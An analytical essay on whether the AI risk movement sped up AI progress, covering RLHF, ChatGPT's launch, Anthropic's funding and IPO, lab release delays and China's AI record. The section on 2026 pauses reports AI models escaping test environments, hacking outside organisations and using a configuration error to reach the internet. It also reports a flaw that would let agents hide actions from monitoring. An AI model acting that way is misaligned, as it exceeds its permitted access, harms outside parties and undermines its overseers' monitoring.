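Christiano thought that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations. He pointed to two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which was trained by supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. The comparisons he had seen showed real but modest differences. One commenter disagreed, having tried ChatGPT on the day it came out and found it much better at dialogue than the older model. Comparing the two earlier models doesn't reliably isolate the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may have changed other things between them, such as the training text. The older model also depended on human feedback, since OpenAI trained it on the answers that reviewers had rated highest.

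In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The bot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that companies needed RLHF to make a product they could sell.

This is weak evidence because it depends on Branwen's guess and because Bing had other problems. One commenter noted that Sydney repeated itself a lot, while OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, both trained without RLHF, did not. That suggests Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Bing also read live web pages, and some users were planting text there to provoke it. Habryka accepted that poor data might be the explanation, but he remained sceptical and offered to bet on it.

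Another commenter suggested that RLHF improves good answers only slightly but prevents more of the bad ones, and that companies care most about bad answers when deciding whether to launch. This seems the most likely explanation, and it gives RLHF a real but limited role. A small company that called its chatbot a research preview could accept more bad answers than Google could.

Other people would have developed RLHF eventually. The 2017 paper cites earlier research on learning from preferences, including a formal framework from 2012. Christiano said that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have done RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka replied that Schulman had safety motives too, and asked for examples of RLHF teams with no connection to Christiano. He didn't count Anthropic, which had an unreleased chatbot,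 because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind had described an RLHF chatbot called Sparrow in September 2022, but Irving had helped build it.

So Habryka was right that there was little independent work on RLHF for language models before ChatGPT. *InstructionCP* describes several later methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model, but they date from 2023 and 2024, when the value of such training was already well known. Without the movement, RLHF for language models might have come a year or two later, though this is a guess. Companies could still have launched chatbots without it, using supervised training and filters.

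### Google's unreleased chatbots

Google already had Meena and LaMDA in 2022, and LaMDA was convincing enough that one engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed in June that it could think and feel like a child aged 7 to 9. Fortune (2022) reports that Google fired him in July for breaking its security rules.

In an April 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called LaMDA an early version of ChatGPT. Google had let the public try LaMDA in a restricted form in 2022. Pichai said Google couldn't release it fully because nobody had yet put the whole system through RLHF, and the version he saw was much more toxic. He also thought Google had a higher standard for new products than OpenAI did because it had spent years measuring the quality of search results. The AI commentator Bouchard suspects that Google was also protecting its search business, which earned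 about $175 billion a year.

Pichai's remark about toxicity supports Habryka's view that RLHF mattered for launching a product. But Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT came out. Bouchard calls the launch a disaster. If Google could announce a LaMDA chatbot that quickly, it had held back partly because it was unwilling to take the risk.

Pichai says Google would have launched its own chatbot even without ChatGPT. In October 2025 he said this would have happened "maybe a few months down the line", according to NDTV. In the 2026 interview he said about nine months. He has a reason to make OpenAI's lead look short, so nine months is the safer estimate. Google might also have kept postponing a product that threatened its main source of income.

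### Was the money coming anyway?

Google's plans changed quickly after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*, citing The New York Times, reports that management declared a "code red" and that Pichai moved several teams to AI work. Google also merged Google Brain with DeepMind and, Business Insider (2024) reports, brought its founders back to help with products. By April 2026, Pichai said, yearly capital spending had grown from $30 billion to about $180 billion. ChatGPT's release can't explain all of this growth, because most of it came long afterward, when better models and paying customers justified the spending.

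Microsoft was already preparing to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, according to May 2026 court testimony reported by GeekWire. The two companies were negotiating by that summer. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a draft of a book by Nadella about a dinner at Bill Gates's house on 24 August 2022, where Altman demonstrated a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. So before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI was already preparing a stronger chatbot and had shown it to its largest investor.

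The deal was not yet certain, however. Altman had told his staff that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment, and ChatGPT's success must have made the decision easier. By early 2023 Microsoft had invested a total of about $13 billion and was aiming for a return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Some of this spending took the place of other AI work. Nadella testified that Microsoft couldn't afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams had to go without some of the computing they wanted.

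OpenAI also expected competition. On 1 October 2022, Altman emailed its board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does" (reproduced in Willison 2026). Stability AI was the company behind the popular image generator Stable Diffusion. The email shows that Altman expected someone else to release such a model to the public before long, although the email isn't about ChatGPT and a downloadable GPT-3 would have been harder to use. He also hoped that releasing one would make it harder for new competitors to raise money, whereas ChatGPT's success made investors keener to fund them.

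The court evidence therefore supports Christiano's view that ChatGPT mostly brought investment forward. If OpenAI had launched its chatbot with GPT-4 instead, the boom would have started about 15 weeks later. If the earlier calculation about late money is right, a delay in spending delays AI progress by roughly half to three-quarters as long, so progress would have come at most 7 to 11 weeks later. The delay would probably have been one or two months, since Microsoft's money was already coming and buyers in 2023 were partly bidding up the price of scarce chips. That is more than Christiano's central guess and a little less than Habryka's.

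If everyone had instead waited nine months for Google, the same calculation gives a delay in progress of up to five to seven months. Without OpenAI, that wait would overlap with the year or two someone else would have needed to build a model like GPT-3, so the two delays can't simply be added. A company that built such a model in 2021 or 2022 would also have had a commercial reason to turn it into a chatbot.

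## After 2020, did safety-minded labs speed progress up or slow it down?

Safety-minded labs did both, but they probably sped progress up more than they slowed it down. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by a group from OpenAI, became a serious competitor to OpenAI and has probably brought progress forward by zero to three months. Safety-minded labs also held back finished models and paused training. Most of these delays had little effect on the field, because rivals kept going and the labs' own research mostly continued.

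### The split at OpenAI

Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela had been its vice president of safety and policy. At least nine other employees left with them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. Anthropic's founders included Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan, who had led the study of scaling laws.

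The journalist Karen Hao, in her book about OpenAI, describes a dispute over safety and power. Amodei had wanted to train GPT-3 as fast as possible, using all 10,000 graphics chips in a new supercomputer from Microsoft, but not to release it immediately. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. Amodei and others complained to board members that Altman had let them think they had a say in that release and in the Microsoft deal when he had already decided. Hao thinks Amodei also wanted more control over how AI developed.

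The group's own research on scaling laws gave them a reason to hurry. It implied that each new leading model would cost much more to train than the last, so a new company had to start soon or fall too far behind. One of those who left told Hao that they were "on a clock".

### From worried donors to Wall Street

People who feared AI paid for most of Anthropic's first two years. Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Anthropic (2021) also lists Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as investors, but doesn't give individual sums.

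Sam Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's $580 million second round, announced on 29 April 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022). His exchange, FTX, paid $500 million for a stake of about 8%, as the cryptocurrency news site Unchained reports from court documents. That was about 71% of the $704 million raised in the two rounds. Anthropic had about 40 staff at the time.

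Commercial investors took over the funding within a year. Google invested $300 million in Anthropic in late 2022 for a stake of about 10%, according to a Financial Times report cited in Data Center Dynamics' *Google invested $300m in AI firm Anthropic, gains it as cloud customer*. The two companies announced their partnership in February 2023, and Mollman (2023) notes that Anthropic also got the cloud computing it needed. In May 2023 the venture capital firm Spark Capital led a $450 million round that included Google and the investment arms of Salesforce and Zoom. Anthropic said a Spark partner joined its board.

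On commercial money alone, Anthropic might have reached the same size a year later, because investors in 2021 and 2022 would probably have offered less money on worse terms. Google paid a price that valued the company at about $3 billion, while FTX's price implied about $6 billion. The real gap may be smaller, because FTX's 8% could be its share after later investors had diluted it. By the middle of 2023, the movement's money was easy to replace. Mistral, a French company with no product, raised €105 million that June, within weeks of its founding.

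In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a review of the document Anthropic had to publish before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) counts $141 billion raised by then. The company's first two funding rounds make up half of one percent of that total.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives the revenue from the same document.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
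|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion |

*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for the year had reached $33.2 billion by the end of September 2026. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge caused by a rise in its own valuation. It sold $81.3 billion of shares in November and was valued at around $2 trillion after its first day of trading.

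Amodei said that day that his staff had built "the most capable AI systems", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He had some support for this, as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first in late September in the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models on a set of tests.

### If Anthropic had never existed

Without Anthropic, its founders would have worked somewhere else, most obviously at OpenAI. OpenAI lost much of the leadership of its GPT-3 project around the end of 2020 and finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. It might have finished sooner if those people had stayed. But they had also objected to how quickly OpenAI put GPT-3 on sale, so they might have argued for holding back a chatbot. Their departure probably slowed research at the leading lab a little and made it easier for that lab to launch products.

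The bigger question is how competition from Anthropic affected OpenAI. In mid-2023 a commenter on an online forum guessed that Anthropic's existence would make transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, arrive three to five months earlier. The commenter called the estimate vague and based it mostly on a belief that OpenAI would have released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 later without Anthropic.

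The commenter reasoned that, apart from Anthropic, almost no company was close to OpenAI. Google had not been a serious competitor in the seven months since ChatGPT came out, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have stayed at the level of ChatGPT for longer, then offered GPT-4 for a while without add-ons such as plugins and a tool for running code. Anthropic had also just launched a version of Claude that could read about 75,000 words at once, and OpenAI would have to respond to that too. The commenter expected the effect to grow, because earlier products bring in money and talent earlier, and better AI helps build the next AI.

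The post's author replied that releasing a product some months early does not bring transformative AI forward by the same number of months. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, its researchers would have kept working. Existing AI companies had enough money to work at nearly full speed until GPT-4 came out, and GPT-4 would have impressed investors just as much. Policymakers would also have noticed AI later, so regulation might have come later. The author also rejected the idea that the effect would grow. The demonstrations that attract money and talent would almost certainly have happened anyway, and bringing them all forward by three months can bring transformative AI forward by three months at most.

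The reply is more convincing. Even if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back until GPT-4 was ready, AI progress would have been delayed by only one or two months. Anthropic was responsible for only part of that speedup, because Altman was also worried about Stability AI. There is even less evidence that Anthropic affected GPT-4's release date, since OpenAI was by then also competing with Google.

However, the estimate covers a period when Anthropic was small. It earned $41 million in all of 2023, and it now earns more than that in a day. Many programmers began using its models in 2024, and OpenAI and Google had to respond. This pressure presumably shortens the time between finishing a model and releasing it, but that gain doesn't grow from year to year. A lab that cuts the wait from four months to two stays two months ahead of where it would have been, unless training also gets faster.

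Anthropic's spending adds less to progress than its size suggests. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, but chips have been scarce for much of the boom. Without Anthropic, many of its chips would have gone to rivals, perhaps at lower prices.

Anthropic has probably brought progress forward by zero to three months. This estimate is a judgement, and it could be too low if Anthropic's coding tools have made AI researchers everywhere much more productive. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that using AI in its research may make its models improve faster than its safety work, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

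### Labs without such roots

Meta, Microsoft and Mistral show what the competition might have looked like without safety-minded founders. There was little such competition before ChatGPT. Hao writes that after GPT-3, researchers at Meta asked for resources to build large language models, but their leaders weren't interested, so the researchers gathered what computing power they could on their own. Microsoft relied on OpenAI.

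Other companies moved quickly after ChatGPT. Microsoft put a chatbot into Bing within ten weeks, and Mistral released its first model about five months after its founding. In July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4 came out, Meta released Llama 3.1, which had 405 billion weights and roughly matched GPT-4 by Meta's own tests. So a rich company with no roots in the movement could match GPT-4 in a little over a year, but only after OpenAI had shown that the approach worked. Mistral is also an imperfect example of a company without such roots, because one of its three founders came from DeepMind, though the other two came from Meta.

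These companies were also more open. Meta and Mistral let anyone download their models, which helped other developers catch up. Anthropic said in March 2023 that it generally didn't publish research that would make models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. If a company like Meta had taken Anthropic's place, there would have been as much competition and more sharing, and the field might have moved slightly faster.

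### Finished models that stayed private

Labs with roots in the movement have delayed releases or stopped training several times for stated reasons of safety or security.

| When | What the lab held back or stopped | For how long | Would an ordinary company have done it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI: the full GPT-2 | almost 9 months | Probably not for this reason |
| 2022–2023 | Anthropic: the first Claude | most of a year | Perhaps, to protect its reputation |
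| 2022–2023 | OpenAI: GPT-4 | about 7 months | Yes, but perhaps for less time |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI: training of its latest models for release | 2 weeks | Yes |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic: outside hacking tests and its riskier training | several weeks | Probably |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 11 days | Yes |

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only a small version. It feared that people would use the full model to write convincing fake news and spam, so it released larger versions in stages and the full one in November. The delay did little to slow the field, because OpenAI had described the method in a paper. By September, Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large.

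Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The public got access in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT came out. If Anthropic had launched Claude in June 2022 and the public had reacted as it later did to ChatGPT, the investment boom would have started six months sooner. By the earlier calculation of how delayed investment affects progress, AI would now be three or four months further along.

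That is an upper limit, because Anthropic had about 40 people and far too little computing power to serve millions of users, and an early chatbot might have failed. But even a third of that effect would roughly equal the speedup Anthropic caused by competing with OpenAI in 2023.

Without Anthropic, there would have been no Claude to release, so compared with that world, holding Claude back in 2022 didn't slow progress. It only kept Anthropic from speeding progress up. The same is true of OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2, compared with a world without OpenAI. These decisions matter for judging how the labs behaved, but they can't mean that the movement delayed progress overall.

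OpenAI had a basic version of GPT-4 in August 2022 and released the finished model on 14 March 2023. In between, it trained the model further with human feedback and tested it by having outside experts try to get it to do harmful things. Any large company would have done some of this, since a chatbot that insults customers or explains how to make poison is bad for business. Google was even more cautious with LaMDA. The public didn't wait the full seven months for GPT-4, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot was already running on it in February.

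Holding back a finished model also delays customers and investors more than it delays researchers. OpenAI's staff could use GPT-4 from August 2022, learn from it and plan the next model. Because of the delay, the field lost whatever rivals would have learned from seeing GPT-4 earlier, plus some months of revenue and excitement.

### The pauses of 2026

The pauses in 2026 were different because they stopped training itself. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In response, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. This also stopped some training, because models need to run code to practise programming.

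OpenAI fairly quickly restored a more restricted way of running code, then checked each kind of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. A second reason for the pause was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports. Smaller training runs and tests continued, but the largest planned run stayed on hold longer, until OpenAI restarted it on 28 August.

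In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. This time it used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems. They found several, including previously unknown flaws in widely used software. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

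Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly set up tests.

Almost any company would have paused after its software broke into other people's computers, if only for fear of lawsuits. The movement's influence shows more in how OpenAI handled the pause. OpenAI wanted more evidence that its models would behave as intended before it started its largest training run, whereas a company worried only about security could have fixed the leaks and carried on. OpenAI also let two safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, look for weaknesses in its internal systems. They found one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times'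 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI says that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but its two main pauses add up to 25 days and covered only part of its work. The delay to the field must have been smaller, because when the leading lab pauses, the world's best model is delayed by the length of the pause or by the lab's lead over its nearest rival, whichever is shorter. In 2026 several labs were close together, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, in the middle of OpenAI's second pause. The two companies' summer pauses may have overlapped, which would have delayed the field more, but Google and others were still training. Together the pauses probably delayed the field by two weeks at most.

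A much longer delay would require the labs to slow down together. Amodei called for this in September 2026, in an essay that Moran quotes. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to make AI safer. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he promised to take "as long as is necessary" to train and release its models. But Mowshowitz concludes from the company's filing that it won't slow down on its own, except to let outside evaluators in. He thinks its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and he reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

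## What does China's record show?

China's record supports the view that face and speech recognition would have advanced about as fast without the AI risk movement, but it is poor evidence about large language models. China had rich technology companies, good engineers and a government that wanted AI, while hardly anyone there was warning of catastrophe. This makes it a natural comparison, except where research from abroad influenced its labs. Chinese labs read the papers of OpenAI and DeepMind and often copied their research directions. This influence on the comparison group, called spillover, affected language models a great deal but hardly affected face recognition.

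### Few people worried about AI before 2023

Some of the fullest accounts of Chinese work on AI safety come from Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing. Kwan Yee Ng, one of its staff, said on the Carnegie Council podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* that discussion of frontier AI safety took off in 2023, after ChatGPT launched. Concordia AI published a report of about 160 pages that October, according to the forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China*.

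Chinese research on the safety of frontier AI then grew quickly, reaching nearly 15 technical papers a month by spring 2024. In July 2026 Concordia AI launched a new version of its platform for monitoring the risks of frontier models, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. So China can serve as an example of a country with almost no AI risk movement only for the years before 2023.

Papers on Chinese language models from before that year also contain little sign of the movement's main fear. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) covers 26 large models released from 2020 to 2022. The developers of 12 of them discussed ethics or governance, and wrote mostly about bias, misuse such as fake news, and the energy used in training.

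The movement's ideas had reached some Chinese readers earlier. A Chinese translation of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2015. In 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed lab, published principles that called for research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. But there is no sign that fear of AI led anyone to found or fund a large lab in China, as it did in London and San Francisco.

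### Faces and voices

Chinese companies worked on speech technology and face recognition because customers would pay for them. iFlytek had sold speech technology since 1999. Three graduates of Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Megvii in 2011, and Tang Xiaoou, a professor in Hong Kong, co-founded SenseTime in 2014. Both sold face recognition to businesses to check people's identities and to police forces to find people.

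Their researchers were soon as good as any in the world. In a standard test of the time, a program had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Facebook's program got 97.35% of the pairs right in early 2014, and a program from Tang's group reached 99.15% a few months later.

ResNet, one of the most important inventions in deep learning, also came from Beijing. Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft's research lab there used it to win the 2015 ImageNet contest. Their network had 152 layers, compared with AlexNet's eight. Networks that deep had been very hard to train, so He's team added shortcuts that carry each block's input past the block and add it to the output. The error fell to 3.6%, from AlexNet's 15.3%, and the transformer later used the same kind of shortcut. An American company paid for this work, but it had the same commercial interest in vision as the Chinese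 companies.

Baidu did well in speech recognition. In December 2015 it described Deep Speech 2, which could learn either English or Mandarin with nearly the same network. However, much of the team worked in California.

These groups were following AlexNet. Liang Wenfeng, who later founded the AI company DeepSeek, told the journalist Lily Yu (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, that ChatGPT impressed outsiders, but AlexNet had shocked insiders in 2012. The movement played no part in AlexNet, so a country that learned from AlexNet is still a fair comparison. The Chinese companies also could not have learned much about faces or speech from the labs the movement helped to start, because DeepMind was mostly working on games and OpenAI opened only at the end of 2015.

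China therefore reached the forefront of computer vision with hardly any AI risk movement of its own and little help from the movement abroad. This fits the American evidence that the movement hardly sped up these technologies. The vision companies also had engineers and computers they could use for other work. KrASIA's *China's Surge in AI Sees Large Language Models Take Center Stage* lists them as one of the three main kinds of company building large models in China, alongside internet giants and new start-ups.

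### AlphaGo and the national plan

The comparison is less reliable from 2016 on, because DeepMind's AlphaGo may have changed Chinese policy. Go is a Chinese game, and a huge Chinese audience watched AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, 3–0 in Wuzhen, China. Less than two months later, China's government published a national AI plan. Its goals were for China to keep up with the leading countries by 2020 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth a trillion yuan (about $150 billion).

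The investor Kai-Fu Lee, who used to run Google's business in China, called the matches China's "Sputnik moment". Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957, frightened the United States into spending far more on science.

But the Chinese government was already interested in AI. In March 2015 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, publicly proposed a national AI project called China Brain. That July the government's "Internet Plus" policy listed AI among its eleven priorities. Four government bodies issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, two months after the match against Lee, so officials had probably started on it before the match. The White House published reports on the future of AI in October 2016, which gave Chinese planners another reason to act.

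AlphaGo probably made AI a higher priority for the Chinese government and may have brought the 2017 plan forward by about a year. This is a guess, because we can't observe what the government would have done without the matches.

The plan matters here because of the state labs that opened soon afterwards. Zhejiang Lab opened in September 2017, Peng Cheng Lab in March 2018 and BAAI in November 2018. Ding and Xiao describe these labs as a change from the government's usual research grants. The labs combined money, computers and researchers from government, companies and universities, which suits expensive models. They often built or funded the models themselves. Ding and Xiao describe BAAI as China's most ambitious project openly aimed at AGI.

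Some of this state support may therefore trace back to AlphaGo, and so in a small way to the movement that helped DeepMind's founders meet their first big investor. But the link is weak, because Zhejiang Lab opened so soon after the plan that its sponsors had probably been preparing it for some time, and Peng Cheng Lab was also part of a regional development policy for the area around Shenzhen and Hong Kong.

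### Chinese answers to GPT-3

Chinese labs started building very large language models only after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. That December, BAAI and Tsinghua University released CPM, which Ding and Xiao describe as China's first large pre-trained model. It had 2.6 billion weights, not quite twice as many as GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced 22 months earlier. Less than five months after CPM, Huawei and its partners released PanGu-α, which had about 80 times as many weights.

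| Model | Main developer | Date | Months after GPT-3 | Weights | Training compute compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei | April 2021 | 11 | 207 billion | about one-fifth |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | BAAI | June 2021 | 12 | 1.75 trillion, sparse | not published |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | October 2021 | 16 | 245 billion | about 1.1 times |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | December 2021 | 19 | 260 billion | about the same |

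Comparing models by their number of weights makes the Chinese labs look faster than they were. Ding and Xiao write that Chinese developers released models larger than GPT-3 within a year of its release, citing PanGu-α and Yuan 1.0. This is right for PanGu-α, but Yuan 1.0 took 16 months. Huawei also stopped training its largest PanGu-α model after 40 billion tokens (short pieces of text), while GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion. Alibaba planned to train its PLUG model for 120 days but stopped after 35.

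Wu Dao 2.0 got the most attention abroad, with headlines about a Chinese model ten times the size of GPT-3. Ding and Xiao think the coverage was exaggerated. Wu Dao 2.0 was a family of separate models for text, images and other tasks, and no paper clearly describes the one with 1.75 trillion weights. The number of weights is also a bad guide to how much compute a sparse model took to train. Alibaba's M6-10T, for example, had 10 trillion weights but was trained with less than 2% of the compute used for GPT-3.

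Yuan 1.0 was the first Chinese model to match GPT-3 in compute. Whether Titan also matched it is less certain, because Ding and Xiao give two figures for Titan's compute. In their text, Titan used about as much as GPT-3, based on Baidu's estimate of 28 days on 2,048 Nvidia chips, but in their table it used about a seventh as much. The higher figure fits the number of chips and days much better.

These developers openly compared themselves with OpenAI. Inspur's researchers compared Yuan 1.0's training compute with GPT-3's in their paper, and BAAI compared Wu Dao 2.0 with GPT-3 and two of OpenAI's image models at its 2021 conference. OpenAI didn't offer GPT-3 in China, and a BAAI expert warned that such restrictions could become a "technological blockade". So GPT-3 gave Chinese labs a method to copy and a model to surpass, as well as a reason to work quickly.

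Chinese labs also changed direction when a Western lab did. Ding and Xiao say the Chinese race for ever larger models died down after DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper showed the value of more training text.

### From ChatGPT to DeepSeek

ChatGPT set off a second, larger rush. By May 2023 China had developed at least 79 large language models, according to a state research institute's report cited in China Daily's *Nation sets impressive pace on AI applications* (2023). MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* notes that the first eight approved models, led by Baidu's Ernie Bot, became available to the public only in August 2023, and attributes the late start to heavy state regulation. The number of approved models later rose to 117.

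The number of models is a poor measure of original work. Liang said in July 2024 that when ChatGPT came out, Chinese investors and big technology companies thought the gap was too large and chose to focus on applications. His interviewer added that most Chinese companies copied the design of Meta's Llama. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates the interview.

DeepSeek is the most interesting Chinese case because Liang wanted to build AGI and had his own money. He ran High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI to trade, and had believed since his student days that AI would change the world. He owned 100 graphics chips by 2015 and 1,000 by 2019, and in 2021 High-Flyer paid for a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Liang told Yu that a few chips would have been enough for trading, and that he bought the rest mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do.

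ChinaTalk notes that DeepSeek's mission statement doesn't mention safety or the stakes for humanity, only curiosity about AGI. So rich people can fund an AGI lab without fearing AI. But Liang said that GPT-3 had made the direction clear, and that even in 2021 most people couldn't understand why he was buying so many chips. He started hiring for DeepSeek at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT was becoming popular, and announced the new company the following May. One of its first aims was to replicate GPT-4.

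Liang expected copying to be fairly easy. In May 2023 he predicted that big companies and start-ups would all have their own language models by the next year, since OpenAI was leading the way and everyone could work from published papers and code. He said replication might take only a few training runs, whereas research needed many experiments and cost far more.

A year later Liang was unhappy with this arrangement. He thought "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation", not the one or two years by which people often said China was behind the United States. He said Chinese companies had got used to better chips arriving every 18 months without any effort of their own and were treating the scaling law the same way, although researchers in the West had worked for generations to produce both.

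DeepSeek invented a new form of attention, the part of a transformer that weighs how relevant each word is to the others. The new form needed only 5% to 13% of the usual memory. DeepSeek could then charge about a seventieth of OpenAI's price for GPT-4 Turbo, and this low price started a price war in China. But DeepSeek was improving a kind of model that Google had invented and OpenAI had shown to be worth the money. R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, came out four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model.

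### How far behind is China now?

Most careful estimates put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures how long a Chinese model took to match each leading American one. Since 2023 the gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The estimate covers models up to about December 2025.

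The average gap is more reliable than the gap for any single model. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 in September 2025, slightly below the 146.8 that OpenAI's o3 scored in April. But the uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max is 139.8 to 153.2. The bottom of that range is close to the score of DeepSeek's R1 from January 2025, and the top is above the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

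Government testers found similar gaps in 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, then six months old. Z.ai had claimed much more, placing its model's coding ability between those of two recent versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. In April, CAISI had put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind, Inc. Russia reports.

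In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills. The Chinese models GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed about as well as leading American models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and also tried them on longer simulated attacks, where the Chinese models did worse. It warns that the result doesn't carry over to other abilities. The tests may also slightly underrate the Chinese models, because the testers made no special effort to get the best out of them.

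The gap may have widened since. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) cites an Epoch AI estimate of a six- to seven-month gap between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and warns that the gap could grow to nine months.

Other reports say the gap has almost gone. Stanford University's AI Index found that it had "effectively closed", since Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports an October estimate of 3%, based on the LiveBench test, where DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4.

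These findings are compatible with a gap of several months, because they measure differences in test scores rather than time. When the best models all get most of the questions right, a much better model can score only slightly higher. Labs can also train for the tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks they are behind on, and that GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than the best American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British and American institutes jointly found that Kimi K3, another leading Chinese model, was a long way behind on hacking.

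All the estimates in months also depend on release dates. They understate the lead of an American lab that keeps a finished model private for half a year, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

### Chips, data and money

China also differs from the United States in ways unrelated to the movement, and most of them slow China down. The United States began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Liang said in 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but the bans on chips were. He also estimated that Chinese labs needed four times as much computing as the best foreign labs for the same result. They needed twice as much because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they got less out of their data. The chip shortage has since got worse. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because the United States made it harder for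 Chinese companies to rent chips elsewhere in Asia.

But the general chip controls can't explain why Chinese labs were late to GPT-3's level, because all four models in the table came out before those controls began in October 2022. Only three of the 26 projects that Ding and Xiao studied reported training without Nvidia's chips. One of the three was from Huawei, which had been under separate American restrictions since 2019.

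Chinese and American labs differ less in their training data than people often suppose. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and that large Chinese platforms such as WeChat are closed to outside companies. Labs in both countries therefore train mostly on the same, largely Western, internet. Chinese labs have more trouble with the specialised data used in later training, which they still buy.

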